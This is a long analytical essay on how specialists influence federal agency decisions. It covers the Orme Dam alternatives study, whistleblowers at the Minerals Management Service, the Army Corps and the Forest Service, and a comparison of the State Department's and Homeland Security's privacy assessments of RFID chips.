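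Listing the Yavapai's loss as one criterion among others also implied that a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for it. A planner very sympathetic to Fort McDowell could have given the loss more weight, but under this method planners could still have chosen a dam if its other benefits were large enough.

The planners could fairly have replied that someone had to choose, and that the Yavapai had done worse when officials chose without a careful comparison. In the 1976 statement, officials had acknowledged the relocation and still preferred the dam. Refusing to compare would also have left the decision to members of Congress, some of whom had already made up their minds. Senator Barry Goldwater said in 1977 that a reservoir would have made the tribe's land on its shores worth perhaps $100,000 an acre.

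The planners could have met the Yavapai's objection without abandoning analysis by ruling out any plan that moved a community from its land against its will and comparing the rest. The viability rule gave the Forest Service's biologists grounds to insist on a similar limit for owls. No such rule protected Fort McDowell, and Congress had instead allowed the Interior Secretary to take the land.

The Yavapai sometimes argued in economic terms. Minnie Williams wrote to a Senate committee in 1975 that inflation was reducing the value of money while land was becoming more valuable. The tribe also defended the reservation as a source of income. It had about 800 cattle and a successful sand and gravel business, and Yavapai farmers took about twenty tons of honey a year from more than 13,000 hives. In 1990 the tribe accepted a settlement of its water claims that included $25 million and a 99-year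 lease of some of its water to Phoenix. The Yavapai were willing to bargain over some things, but they refused to put a price on the homeland. A method that treats every loss alike leaves out that distinction.

### Advocates of a method

In Taylor's theory, specialists press for the values of their own field. The New Guard's distinctive value was a belief in fair procedure, which meant accepting the dam if the procedure favored it. The Arizona office's three recommendations fit this description, since an advocate for the river or for the Yavapai would surely have left Plan 3 out.

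This neutrality probably made the younger staff more effective within the agency. An engineer can dismiss a biologist as someone who dislikes dams, but it is harder to object to holding every option to the same tests for cost, water and floods. Elected officials could also drop the dam without conceding every point to its opponents, because they could point to a plan that performed nearly as well.

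The same neutrality is a weakness when the procedure leaves something out. An advocate for a cause notices when an assessment understates the harm to it, because the conclusion looks wrong. An analyst who checks only whether the work followed the method may notice nothing wrong, and may even regard people who reject the method as an obstacle, although they could be the only ones who know what it missed. Managers who want a particular result can influence the figures without winning such an analyst over, as the Corps did at Gillham Dam with an interest rate from the 1950s.

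These ideas may not have reached Reclamation through NEPA alone. Nelson Plummer, a Reclamation engineer, described another source in the Central Arizona Project's *CAP Oral History* (2004). In the 1960s the federal government sent 83 people from across its agencies to seven universities. Plummer spent a year at Stanford, studying a planning and budgeting system that Robert McNamara's staff had introduced at the Defense Department. He later reviewed impact statements at the Interior Department, Reclamation's parent, where his job was to judge how they dealt with alternatives rather than whether the ecology was right.

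One of those statements, for the proposed Auburn Dam in California, was Reclamation's first. Plummer recalled that it was about 21 pages long and that the agency's commissioner did not take it well when he told him it was inadequate. By 1983 the draft statement on the Arizona plans rested on 15 technical reports. Even if NEPA had not taught people with Plummer's training to think in terms of alternatives, it gave them a document to criticize and gave others a reason to listen to them.

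Consultants also did much of the work. Reclamation hired Dames and Moore to help define and evaluate the plans and to prepare the draft statement, and the firm subcontracted the archaeology. Stone and Ayres wrote one of the resulting reports. The consultants' role makes it hard to tell how much the younger employees contributed. Those employees may have shaped the study by deciding what the consultants should compare, but some of the technical skill came from people who would not stay at the agency and influence the next project.

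### Why the dam lost

Given the timing, the formal comparison probably did not decide the matter alone. In late September 1981, Yavapai marchers, 70 by Matsui's count and 100 by Cooper's, walked for three days to the state capitol in Phoenix. They called the walk the second Trail of Tears, after the forced march of 1875. On 29 September the county's Board of Supervisors conceded that the dam would not work for flood control. On 22 October Goldwater, Senator Dennis DeConcini and Representative John Rhodes, all of whom had supported the dam, declared it dead. By the time Watt announced his decision the next month, the dam had lost most of the political support that had sustained it since 1977.

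The march cannot be the whole explanation either, since the Yavapai had opposed the dam for at least sixteen years by then. Environmental groups joined them in the mid-1970s because the lake would flood the nesting sites of bald eagles, then an endangered species, and archaeologists pointed to ancient settlements at the site. Udall and Governor Bruce Babbitt came to support the tribe's position in the late 1970s. This coalition made the dam harder to defend, but supporters could still say that Phoenix needed it.

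The case for Orme Dam weakened as the study went on. After more floods in December 1978 and February 1980, Representative Bob Stump argued that 76 Yavapai families had to move to protect hundreds of thousands of people. But the Corps of Engineers found that Orme Dam would not have prevented the 1978 flood damage in Phoenix. Even in Plan 3, as the Bureau of Reclamation described it, Cliff and Roosevelt dams provided the flood control and the dam at the confluence only stored water, so protecting Phoenix did not require flooding Fort McDowell.

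Dam safety also helped, for reasons unrelated to the Yavapai. In 1978 Congress directed the Interior Secretary to keep Reclamation's dams structurally sound. The planners combined this task with the search for flood control and storage because the work would happen in the same places at about the same time. Since Roosevelt Dam needed work anyway, Reclamation could add flood space there as part of the same project. A study of storage alone might have made the confluence look like a much better site.

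Carter's objection mattered mainly because it led to the study. His successor's administration killed the dam, so party politics explains little of the result. No court stopped the dam either. Matsui's history of the campaign mentions no lawsuit over the impact statement, and the Yavapai relied on votes, publicity and political allies. Officials may still have worried about a lawsuit, since judges had stopped other dams over inadequate statements, but the documented pressure was political.

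The study's clearest contribution was a good alternative, Plan 6. Reclamation's engineers had told Udall in the 1960s that the project could manage without Orme Dam, but nobody had then worked out a substitute in enough detail to reassure Phoenix. An earlier proposal to enlarge two existing dams had run into trouble in 1976, when the Arizona State Museum reported that it would damage archaeological sites. Plan 6 came with figures for costs, benefits and flood flows that a senator could compare with the dam's. It supplied nearly as much water as Plan 3 and had greater economic benefits, so Watt never had to say how much extra water would have justified moving the Yavapai.

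## Specialists who were sidelined, absorbed or punished

The younger analysts at Reclamation helped decide which plans their agency would compare, and the agency published the results. Specialists elsewhere have often had less influence, for different reasons. Managers sideline specialists by consulting them only after settling the design, or by leaving their findings out of the assessment. An agency absorbs specialists when it co-opts them and they stop raising objections that outsiders with the same training would raise. Managers punish specialists for dissent by reprimanding them, transferring them or taking away their work.

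A biologist who loses an argument has not necessarily been sidelined, absorbed or punished. A manager who hears an objection, gives a reason for rejecting it and records both has still used the biologist's advice. It is more worrying when the objection disappears from the file.

Rules about who must see a draft can help specialists whom managers ignore, and legal protection can help those whom managers punish. Neither does much about absorption, because absorbed specialists have no complaint to make.

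### Arctic drilling at the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies until the department replaced it after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Its Alaska office had to assess the environmental effects of lease sales and of companies' exploration plans. The fullest independent account of that office is *Offshore Oil And Gas Development* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO staff interviewed all 19 people in the office's two environmental sections in 2009 and reviewed eight of the 11 assessments the office issued from 2003 to 2008.

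Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that helps government whistleblowers, published emails about a dispute over species that ships and drilling rigs might carry into Arctic waters. According to PEER's *Invasive Species Threat from Arctic Offshore Drilling Ignored*, biologist Jeff Childs warned his superiors in June 2006 that some of these species could do far more harm than a large oil spill and that the Coast Guard's existing rules would not keep them out. Managers replied that the matter was the Coast Guard's responsibility. They took him off the issue because, according to one email, he had "refused to implement" the department's policy on it, and he later resigned.

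GAO did not name the biologist but confirmed the main point. A specialist's draft for a 2006 assessment of seismic surveys had warned about invasive species and suggested ways to limit the damage. Managers deleted the analysis, and the final version mentioned the subject only under the heading "Resources Not Considered Further". The specialist said managers had overruled him without providing documents to support the change. GAO acknowledged that the managers might have had valid reasons, but nobody could check because the office had no set procedure for recording them.

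The office also controlled what its analysts could see. In April 2008 headquarters ordered that all staff working on environmental analyses receive companies' reports within one working day. It also required managers to discuss any changes to an analysis with the relevant specialist, and document the discussion, before making them final. Managers in Alaska did not pass the order on until GAO asked about it more than a year later, when only one of 12 analysts had heard of it. They shared information on a "need-to-know" basis instead. One analyst working on a proposed lease sale was not certain where a pipeline would cross the Alaska Peninsula, which made it hard for him to forecast the effects.

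The managers said they had to protect companies' confidential data, make sure everyone analysed the same scenario, and meet deadlines. These are reasonable aims, but managers in the Gulf of Mexico and Pacific offices told GAO they gave their analysts access to the relevant data, including confidential data.

Between 2003 and 2008, 11 to 50 per cent of the analysts in the assessment section left each year, and almost the whole staff turned over. The agency had no handbook on writing assessments, and managers said that experienced colleagues taught the newcomers. By May 2009 only two of the 11 analysts had been there longer than three and a half years, which left few people who could pass on whatever departing biologists had taught the office about whales or ice.

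Taylor argued that fear of lawsuits makes managers listen to specialists, but it can also lead managers to limit what specialists put on the record, since a judge can use a biologist's written objection against the agency. The agency had reason to fear lawsuits, having acknowledged at least nine recent ones against its decisions. In 2007 managers approved Shell's plan to explore in the Beaufort Sea after a short assessment, although several of their own scientists thought the harm could be significant. Conservation and Alaska Native groups sued, then presented about 60 internal emails that the agency had not released to them. The plaintiffs said the agency had hidden the emails because they recorded the scientists' dissent, while the agency said the law exempted them from disclosure.

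In 2008 an appeals court overturned the approval. According to GAO, the court reasoned that the assessment had discussed gaps in the data at length and then abruptly concluded that any harm would be insignificant. Shell withdrew the plan and submitted another, which delayed exploration by at least three years. In 2009 the court withdrew its opinion without explanation and dismissed the case because the disputed plan no longer existed. The dissenting scientists probably influenced the outcome, but only after somebody leaked their emails.

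### The leaker and the inspector general

The agency traced much of the leaking to Charles Monnett, a wildlife biologist. According to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Charles Monnett* (2012), the deputy regional director, Jeffrey Loman, had staff retrieve about 25,000 emails and found that Monnett had forwarded several hundred to outsiders. Managers did not discipline him at the time. Loman told investigators that a reprimand would only have given Monnett another document to pass to PEER.

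In March 2010 an Interior employee complained to the department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct there. The complaint covered the leaks and a paper by Monnett and a colleague, Jeffrey Gleason, on dead polar bears they had seen from the air in 2004. Al Gore had mentioned the bears in a film, and they had become a symbol of melting ice. The inspector general did not identify the complainant, but PEER's *Monnett OSC Complaint Summary* (2013) names Loman.

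The investigation lasted two and a half years. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General found that Monnett had leaked emails, relied on an incomplete database for the paper and broken procurement rules on a research contract. A forensic review found no sign that anyone had altered the photographs, and federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. The agency that had by then taken over Monnett's office concluded that he had not committed scientific misconduct, but it reprimanded him in September 2012 for forwarding five emails in 2007 and early 2008. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polar bear scientist reprimanded for improper release of government documents* reports that the agency's deputy director noted that the appeals court had cited leaked emails when it overturned the Shell approval.

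The agency suspended Monnett for about six weeks in 2011 and, by PEER's account, gave him unrelated administrative work for the following year. Alaska Public Media's *Scientist Reprimanded Over Emails Settles Case* (2013) reports that others had taken over his research by the time he returned to his old post. He filed a whistleblower complaint and settled it in late 2013, when he was 65. According to GBH's *Polar Bear Researcher Gets $100,000 In Settlement With Feds* (2013), the agency paid him $100,000 and removed the reprimand from his file without admitting liability. He retired and promised not to apply for another job at the Interior Department for five years.

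GAO reported the scientists' allegations without deciding whether they were true, and it attributed the office's legal troubles partly to the missing handbook. PEER went further in its summary of the case, saying that GAO blamed "management pressure" for incomplete assessments that courts had largely rejected. GAO made two recommendations, to write guidance and to share information. It later recorded both as implemented, after the Alaska office issued a directive in June 2010 on access to companies' data and on consulting specialists about changes. The successor agency drafted a guide in 2011 and required every region to follow it. These measures could make it harder for managers to delete a specialist's analysis without explanation, though Monnett's troubles continued for three years after the directive.

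### Donald Sweeney and the Mississippi locks

Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Army Corps of Engineers, was the original technical manager of the economic study for the lock expansion on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. NEPA had little to do with his job, but like a staff biologist he made forecasts that could stop a project. The Army's inspector general later found institutional bias in the study.

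The benefit of longer locks depends on how much grain farmers will ship by barge. Farmers can also sell grain in markets that don't require a river journey, so the amount they ship by barge depends on the cost. Sweeney's model accounted for this. In 1998, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Army Corps Exaggerates Demand For Longer Mississippi River Locks*, the model indicated that longer locks would not be worth building for several decades, if ever. Corps officials ordered changes to the analysis and eventually removed Sweeney from the project.

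In February 2000 Sweeney took his evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees. The Corps had been about to announce its recommendation to the five states along the upper river. Beorkrem (2013) recounts in *Commercial Navigation Expansion Upper Mississippi Hits Snag* that headquarters put the results on hold ten days before the meeting. *The Washington Post* published the story on 13 February.

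The Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, found a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing. This finding obliged the Secretary of Defense to investigate and report back within 60 days (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2000). The Defense Department received all four extensions it requested, so Kaplan did not send the results to the White House and Congress until December.

The Army's inspector general investigated and largely agreed with Sweeney, concluding that officials had manipulated the data to justify the project, according to Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000). News On 6's *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* reports that Kaplan criticized the investigation for not addressing several of Sweeney's charges and the Pentagon for not stating what it would do about the findings. Early in 2001, a National Academy of Sciences review also concluded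 that the Corps had used flawed data.

Kaplan's office gave Sweeney its first Public Servant Award. Before another event in his honour, Corps lawyers told him that speaking about his own case would be "disruptive" and could lead to discipline, according to PEER. He decided to speak anyway, as a private citizen. The Corps later lent him to the University of Missouri–St. Louis, where he was to develop economic models that the Corps and others could use. The arrangement was civil, but it also took Sweeney, whose earlier model had been inconvenient for the Corps, out of the office.

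PEER says the Army disciplined two generals and a colonel. A House member quoted in the Congressional Record (2005) said all three lost their jobs and that Corps leaders had fired Sweeney before he made his disclosure. The speaker was wrong about Sweeney, who was still a Corps economist in December 2000, so the claim about the officers is also somewhat doubtful.

The project survived. In 2005 the House considered a bill authorizing $1.8 billion of work on the locks, although the same speaker said three National Academy reports had concluded that realistic traffic forecasts did not justify it. MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* (2006) reports that a year later the Army's top civilian official for the Corps still called the economic analysis "uncertain" and "inconsistent". Congress could fund the locks whatever the analysis showed. Sweeney won almost every argument about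 the figures, but after six years he had achieved no more than a delay.

### Dissent in the Forest Service

Jeff DeBonis planned timber sales for the Forest Service in several states. In the late 1980s, a district ranger on Oregon's Willamette National Forest ordered him to change his biological opinion on a sale because it sounded like something environmentalists would write. According to PEER's *Jeff DeBonis*, he changed it, gave the original to a local conservation group and urged the group to use it.

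In 1989 DeBonis sent the chief, Dale Robertson, an open letter over the agency's internal email system. He argued that for 20 years the Service had met its timber targets but obeyed NEPA and the forest planning law poorly. The timber industry called for his dismissal, but National Forest Advocates' *National Whistleblower Day* acknowledges that the Service did not comply. Sowards's *Dissenting from within Federal Agencies* quotes the memoir of Jim Furnish, a sympathetic forester, who later called the letter "a career-limiting action". That July DeBonis and one other employee founded the Association of Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics, which had 3,000 members within a year. He left the Service to run it, and in 1993 he also founded PEER.

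In an interview published by the Forest History Society (2017), Robertson said a group like DeBonis's was inevitable once the Service began recruiting widely, because many of the new employees were environmentalists. He called the Service "a sieve" through which information reached interest groups. This alliance between insiders and outsiders fits Taylor's account, though he might not have expected a timber planner to be at the centre of it.

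Forest supervisors in the Northern Region, which covers Montana and northern Idaho, also wrote to Robertson about excessive logging and said the Service was "out of control". Robertson put the letter in his desk and planned to visit in a few months, but someone leaked it to the press. He told the supervisors that the letter had damaged the Service's reputation in Washington more than anything else it had done. By his account, they apologized.

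Robertson suspected the regional forester there, John Mumma, of encouraging the letter. Mumma was a senior line officer rather than a specialist adviser, but he relied on the same laws that specialists used. In 1990 his region sold nearly 30 per cent less timber than its target of 1.1 billion board feet, according to the Lewiston Tribune (1991), and was going to miss the 1991 target too. Republican members of Congress and the administration pressed him to sell more. In August 1991 the Service told him to transfer to Washington, but he retired instead, after 28 years.

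The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Workers Tell of Job Reprisals* reports that Mumma testified to a House panel that the Service had reassigned him because he refused to meet quotas that would have broken federal conservation laws. Robertson disputes this, saying that Mumma had received poor ratings for two years, that employees had filed whistleblower complaints against him, and that some of his own supervisors had asked for a change. He admits that members of Congress from the two states were "all over my back" about the region, but says they never asked him to remove Mumma.

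The committee testimony does not establish whether Mumma's transfer was retaliation, and nothing Robertson said rules it out. A region that refuses to break the law may miss its targets, and its leader may then get a poor rating for missing them. Deciding whether that happened to Mumma would require knowing why his ratings fell and whether his region could lawfully have sold more timber. Robertson did not have to answer either question to transfer him, because government executives of Mumma's rank accept that their superiors can move them.

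### How to recognize absorption

The Army inspector general's finding of institutional bias is the closest thing in these cases to evidence of absorption. According to a passage of the report quoted by CBS News, employees' testimony left the general impression that some "had no confidence in the integrity" of the Corps's studies. Employees who distrusted a study and kept working on it had not adopted the agency's aims, but their work might look much like that of colleagues who had. DeBonis's altered opinion would have looked like agreement if he had not given away the original.

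The supervisors' apology suggests how absorption may begin. They regretted the harm to the Service, which they cared about, though Robertson does not say that they changed their minds about logging. The next time, they might soften their objections or keep them inside the agency. People who admire an agency can do this even when their jobs are not threatened.

Loyalty to an agency is poor evidence that a specialist's professional judgement has changed to suit it. Jack Ward Thomas, a Forest Service scientist, led the team that studied the northern spotted owl and later succeeded Robertson as chief. Robertson approved of him because he "wore green underwear", meaning that he was loyal to the old Forest Service and its people, but also called him as honest and outspoken as anyone he knew.

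### What protected them

Federal whistleblower law, as it stood in these cases, covered disclosures of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A biologist who merely thinks a forecast is too optimistic does not obviously fit any of these categories. Under NEPA, however, leaving a significant harm out of an assessment may be illegal, so a professional disagreement can become a disclosure of illegality. PEER made this argument for Monnett, claiming that three of his emails were evidence of NEPA violations and that the agency had broken two other laws by withholding them from the court record and from its responses to document requests. The settlement included no admission that PEER was right, and the court's withdrawn opinion had left it unclear whether the agency had violated NEPA.

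The law gave Sweeney a hearing, but it had weaknesses even for him, since the department that employed him investigated his charges. The Special Counsel could criticize the department's report and send it to the President and Congress, but Kaplan said that reforming the Corps was up to them. Retaliation could also be hard to challenge, as when a scientist's projects were given to someone else during an inquiry. Mumma complained that he had suffered for refusing an order, which is different from disclosing something. PEER raised a similar claim for Monnett, arguing that he was entitled to ignore an instruction not to discuss the leaked emails because it made no exception for members of Congress.

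Inspectors general helped Sweeney but hurt Monnett. They investigate complaints, which can come from managers as well as specialists. The Interior inquiry could reasonably examine the quality of Monnett's paper and his handling of a contract. But a long investigation may discourage other employees from dissenting, even if it ends without prosecution and the employer finds no scientific misconduct.

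Employee groups gave dissenters publicity and support. PEER says its release of the emails prompted the call in Congress for GAO's investigation. Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics, the group DeBonis founded, still publishes a guide to employees' duties and legal rights, the *Free Speech Booklet* (2017). But publicity can make managers more secretive. Soon after PEER began publishing the emails, the Alaska office told staff not to discuss them with outsiders.

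Professional peers can settle questions that lawyers and investigators cannot. The National Academy's review supported Sweeney's criticism of the data, which made it difficult for the Corps to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee. Professions can also help before a dispute starts. Officials at the Council on Environmental Quality told GAO that the Federal Aviation Administration had worked with a professional society to set numerical criteria for when aircraft noise counts as a significant effect. An analyst can cite such criteria when a manager wants a gentler conclusion. The Alaska office had set criteria for significance as recently as 2007, but managers told GAO that they no longer planned to, because each species would need its own and information about some species was scarce.

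### Failures and successes that leave no record

An inquiry usually needs a document that somebody kept, a person willing to take a risk, and an interested outsider. These conditions favour people who can leave their jobs. Monnett was near the end of his career when he complained, Mumma could retire, and DeBonis was building an organization he could work for. A second-year hydrologist with a mortgage may respond to the same pressure by softening a finding to "may disturb".

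These accounts also leave out successes. When a specialist persuades an engineer to move a road before anybody draws a plan, nobody files a complaint or writes a press release. Since both successes and instances of specialists quietly giving in go unrecorded, these cases are not evidence of how often managers ignore or punish specialists, but they do show how it can happen and which protections fail.

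Comparing offices has similar problems. GAO contrasted Alaska with the Gulf of Mexico office, whose manager said that specialists always wrote the analyses in their own fields and had the information they needed. A few weeks after GAO finished its report, the oil spill that led to the agency's replacement happened in the Gulf. The spill does not prove that anyone had overruled the Gulf's biologists. But when nobody in an office complains, the specialists may be content and doing careful work, or they may share their managers' assumptions, and interviewing a manager will not show which.

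Auditors could learn more by choosing assessments at random, comparing each specialist's first draft with the published text and asking for the reason behind every change. The Alaska office's 2010 directive on consulting specialists about revisions would make this easier if managers kept notes of the discussions. Auditors would find suppressed warnings and some of the successes this way, but they would miss absorption, because an absorbed specialist's first draft would already contain what the manager wanted. To detect absorption, an agency would have to give the same data to an outside biologist who had not seen the original assessment, then compare the two forecasts.

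## Two privacy assessments of one technology, at Homeland Security and the State Department

In the early 2000s, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) both wanted to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a machine can read without touching them, in travel documents. The State Department planned to put them in US passports, and DHS in a form that foreign visitors carry. Both departments had the same duty to assess privacy risks, but one had a much stronger internal advocate. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared the results. The case is useful for judging Taylor's argument that managers listen to specialists because they fear private lawsuits, since managers at both departments had little reason to fear one.

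### The duty to assess privacy

A privacy impact assessment is a study of how an information system could affect the privacy of the people whose data it holds. The *E-Government Act of 2002* requires federal agencies to complete one before they develop or buy technology that handles information in identifiable form. The agency's chief information officer, or someone of similar rank, must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it if practicable. Congress modelled the duty roughly on NEPA. New Zealand and Canada had pioneered such assessments in the 1990s.

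The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decided what an assessment should contain and issued its guidance on 26 September 2003, a week before agencies had to submit assessments with their budget requests (OMB, 2003). OMB told agencies to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, explain the final design, and say which choices they had made because of the assessment. An honest answer to the last item would explain why a project changed, which a Forest Service timber file often does not.

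Outsiders have less power under this law than under NEPA. Agencies do not have to publish a draft or invite comments on it, and in 2006 a federal court let the Transportation Security Administration withhold its drafts from a privacy group. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court by early 2008. OMB could have enforced the duty through the budget, but President George W. Bush had not kept the chief privacy counsellor post his predecessor created there, and a policy analyst with little authority handled privacy.

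### What the departments wrote and did

In February 2005, the State Department proposed a passport with a chip containing the bearer's photograph and the details printed on the data page. The department's published privacy assessment was a page and a half long. Bamberger and Mulligan found that it did not mention RFID, identify any risks or discuss alternatives. The department said in the proposed rule that the chip did not need encryption because it would hold only information anyone could already see in the passport.

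Someone has to open a passport to read its printed page, but a stranger with the right equipment might read an unprotected chip without the owner knowing. This is called skimming, and an attacker could use it to pick out Americans in a crowd. State Department officials had discussed the danger in January 2003 but did not order tests until February 2005, several months after they completed the assessment.

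The State Department later calculated that about 98.5 per cent of the public comments it received were negative, and 2,019 of them raised security or privacy. The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2005) complained, among other things, that the department had not done the assessment the law required. The department then added a shield to the passport's front cover and a system to stop unauthorized readers, as the State Department (2006) announced the following February. The changes delayed the passport by a year. The department had already chosen RFID by then, and Bamberger and Mulligan say it never considered whether that was the right technology.

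DHS wanted its chips for US-VISIT, a programme that recorded foreign visitors entering and leaving the country. Each chip would hold only a number, which border officers would use to find the visitor's record in a database, so anyone who skimmed the chip would not learn the visitor's name. Bamberger and Mulligan credit the department with two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, that described how data would move through the system and charted the threats and countermeasures. The department's chief privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and later assessments and the programme's design reflected some of their concerns.

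The two assessments, from January and September 2004, concerned the wider US-VISIT programme. DHS's *US-VISIT Program, Increment 2 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2004) gives three reasons for the second assessment: the programme would cover more travellers, operate at the 50 busiest land crossings and change how it shared information with law enforcement agencies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, praised "a high-quality PIA" in February 2004. At that time only the first assessment existed, and it covered the collection of fingerprints and photographs at airports and seaports.

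The department assessed the chips in a third document, the *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the US-VISIT Program* (2005). It is dated 1 July, a month before the department began testing the chips at land crossings. By then the department had compared the alternatives and chosen passive tags, which do not transmit constantly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group, noted that the department gave privacy reasons for this choice, including that passive tags would make it harder to track travellers away from the border. Privacy staff may have influenced the choice before anyone wrote the assessment, or the assessment may have justified a choice that engineers had made for other reasons.

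The page counts therefore exaggerate the contrast. The State Department's document was also only a summary. Bamberger and Mulligan tried to obtain a full assessment but thought it quite possible that the department had never done one. Still, before its test began, DHS told the public what its chip would hold and how the system would use it, while the State Department's published assessment of its passport chip did not mention the chip's technology.

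DHS ended its test of the better-assessed system in November 2006 and shut down the database behind it, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Identification Management System* (2007). Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress in February 2007 that the system could not do its main job. GAO had found reliability problems and noted that the chips could not show whether the person leaving was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessments greatly helped to expose these faults. The assessments may have done so, but the system's technical failure was reason enough to abandon it.

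### The privacy officer's position

The 2002 law that created DHS also gave it a privacy officer, the first such post created by federal statute. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, appointed Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who had been the Commerce Department's privacy officer and had worked for the technology company DoubleClick. She reported directly to Ridge and was on his senior leadership team.

The law required Kelly to prepare an annual report to Congress. The wording was ambiguous, and she took it to mean that neither the secretary nor OMB should edit what her office wrote. She kept control of the privacy assessments, although her annual report went through a review. She also spoke to Congress and the press about the department's failures, and could warn colleagues that she might do so.

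At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy, along with many other duties. William Eaton, a career diplomat, held the post until May 2005, and it then stayed vacant for more than a year. Some of the civil servants who did the daily privacy work had impressive experience, but none had Kelly's status or authority.

Kelly recruited lawyers and technologists, several of whom had worked on privacy for regulators or in business. She also placed privacy officers inside the department's operating units, including US-VISIT, which gave her both a central office and people in the units. Corps of Engineers districts had often had to choose between the two. Reviewing the later version of the study for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Robert Rosen (2013) stressed the need for people whom the project teams trust but whose values come from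 elsewhere. He had found in his own research that companies' lawyers also needed to be involved early to influence decisions.

Kelly also persuaded Ridge to create a committee of outside advisers on privacy. Most members came from business and universities, and Bamberger and Mulligan counted only one as a privacy advocate. At its quarterly meetings, officials had to explain their projects to experts whose views they could not predict. Bamberger and Mulligan thought this would make the officials anticipate objections. But the department did not announce the first members until February 2005, so the committee cannot explain the quality of the two assessments from 2004. At most, it influenced the assessment of the chips.

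Bamberger and Mulligan's account of how Kelly worked relies partly on a 2007 telephone interview with her. They report no interview with anyone who had handled privacy at the State Department. Such an official might have described constraints that the published documents do not show.

### Differences that came together

Bamberger and Mulligan say that neither department faced vigorous oversight, but Congress paid more attention to DHS. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, complained publicly in December 2003 that the department had not assessed US-VISIT's biometric technology. DHS published its first assessment on 4 January 2004, the day before the programme began. Only two congressional hearings had included any sustained discussion of privacy assessments, and DHS privacy officers took part in both. Kelly may have needed this attention to get the work done, or she may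 have been about to publish the assessment anyway.

The departments also differed in age. DHS was new, and Kelly's office developed alongside its other routines. An equally able officer at the State Department would have had to change the habits of a much older organization.

The projects differed too. US-VISIT linked several databases and held fingerprints, and under the law an assessment was supposed to be proportionate to a system's size and the sensitivity of its data. Some of the difference in length was therefore appropriate. Passports also had to work with other countries' equipment, which limited the State Department's choice of design. Yet the State Department was dealing with US citizens, while OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held only foreigners' data, so DHS did more than it had to.

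The effects of Kelly's rank, staff and advisers are also hard to separate, because her position and Ridge's support helped her obtain the staff and advisers. The comparison covers only two departments and one project in each, so any of these differences could explain the result.

The period after Kelly resigned is more informative, because the law and the post stayed the same. The post was empty for ten months. Her successor, Hugo Teufel, had little experience of privacy policy beyond legal notices and requests for records, and Chertoff, who had replaced Ridge, moved some of the office's authority to a new policy office. For the 2006 budget year, the department reported that 76 per cent of the systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete, current one, compared with 16 per cent across the government. In 2007 GAO reported that the department had not assessed the privacy risks of a data-mining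 tool it was developing. The decline fits Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation, but Ridge had also left, and Bamberger and Mulligan give no figure from Kelly's time for comparison.

By 2006 the State Department and DHS had almost swapped positions on chips. Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006) reports that State Department officials, made cautious by the uproar over passports, advised DHS against using long-range chips in a new border-crossing card. DHS persisted, although a report by its own advisers had just condemned the use of RFID to identify and track people. A member of the advisory committee wrote in the Cato Institute's *Should Government Identity Documents Use RFID?* that the committee's critical draft had dismayed the units that wanted the chips and the companies that sold them. The committee did not adopt the draft at its September meeting.

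State Department officials had evidently learned something about long-range chips from the complaints of thousands of people, even without a powerful internal advocate. But Bamberger and Mulligan found that the department had still not issued a privacy assessment for the border card by early 2008. It had become more cautious about one technology but no better at assessing others.

### Influence without the threat of a lawsuit

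Kelly found substitutes for the outside litigants in Taylor's theory. She could appeal to Congress, the press or her advisory committee, and managers knew it. But these substitutes depended heavily on the secretary's goodwill. Litigants under NEPA do not need the agency head's support and can still sue after a sympathetic official leaves.

Bamberger and Mulligan (2012), in *PIA Requirements and Privacy Decision-Making in US Government Agencies*, describe privacy as a "secondary mandate", a value that is at best unrelated to an organization's main purpose and at worst in conflict with it. In their earlier article, they recommended that Congress protect the people who promote such values by having privacy officers report to both the agency head and Congress. A bill introduced in 2007 would have given the DHS privacy officer access to all the department's documents and the power to subpoena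 private companies, and would have required the department to report any removal or transfer of the officer.

They acknowledged a difficulty with this advice, since an officer independent enough to criticize a project may find it harder to work closely with the team running it. Legal powers might also achieve little if the officer does not want to use them. Teufel held a post that Kelly had already made more powerful than the statute clearly required.

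Outside groups continued to press agencies, with limited success. EPIC told OMB in 2024 that it had used information requests to make assessments public and had tried to force agencies to write them, but that agencies consistently failed to comply. EPIC campaigns on the issue and sees many of the worst cases, so its comments are better evidence that the failures continued than of how common they were.

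### Homeland Security in 2025 and 2026

DHS has recently published far fewer privacy assessments. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Clears Secret Service Use of Helix Platform* (2026), citing the news site FedScoop, says DHS had issued only a handful by August. DHS had not updated its assessment categories for artificial intelligence, biometrics, cybersecurity and information sharing since about April 2025. The one new assessment of a law enforcement or surveillance system concerned Helix, which the Secret Service uses to combine video, facial recognition and licence plate data around sites such as the White House.

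The Helix assessment candidly acknowledges that combining these sources creates a greater privacy risk than any of them poses alone, and that the cameras record ordinary passers-by. But it does not explain precisely how officials decide who is a "person of interest" for facial recognition. The Secret Service would not say when it began using Helix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it finished the assessment first, as the law requires.

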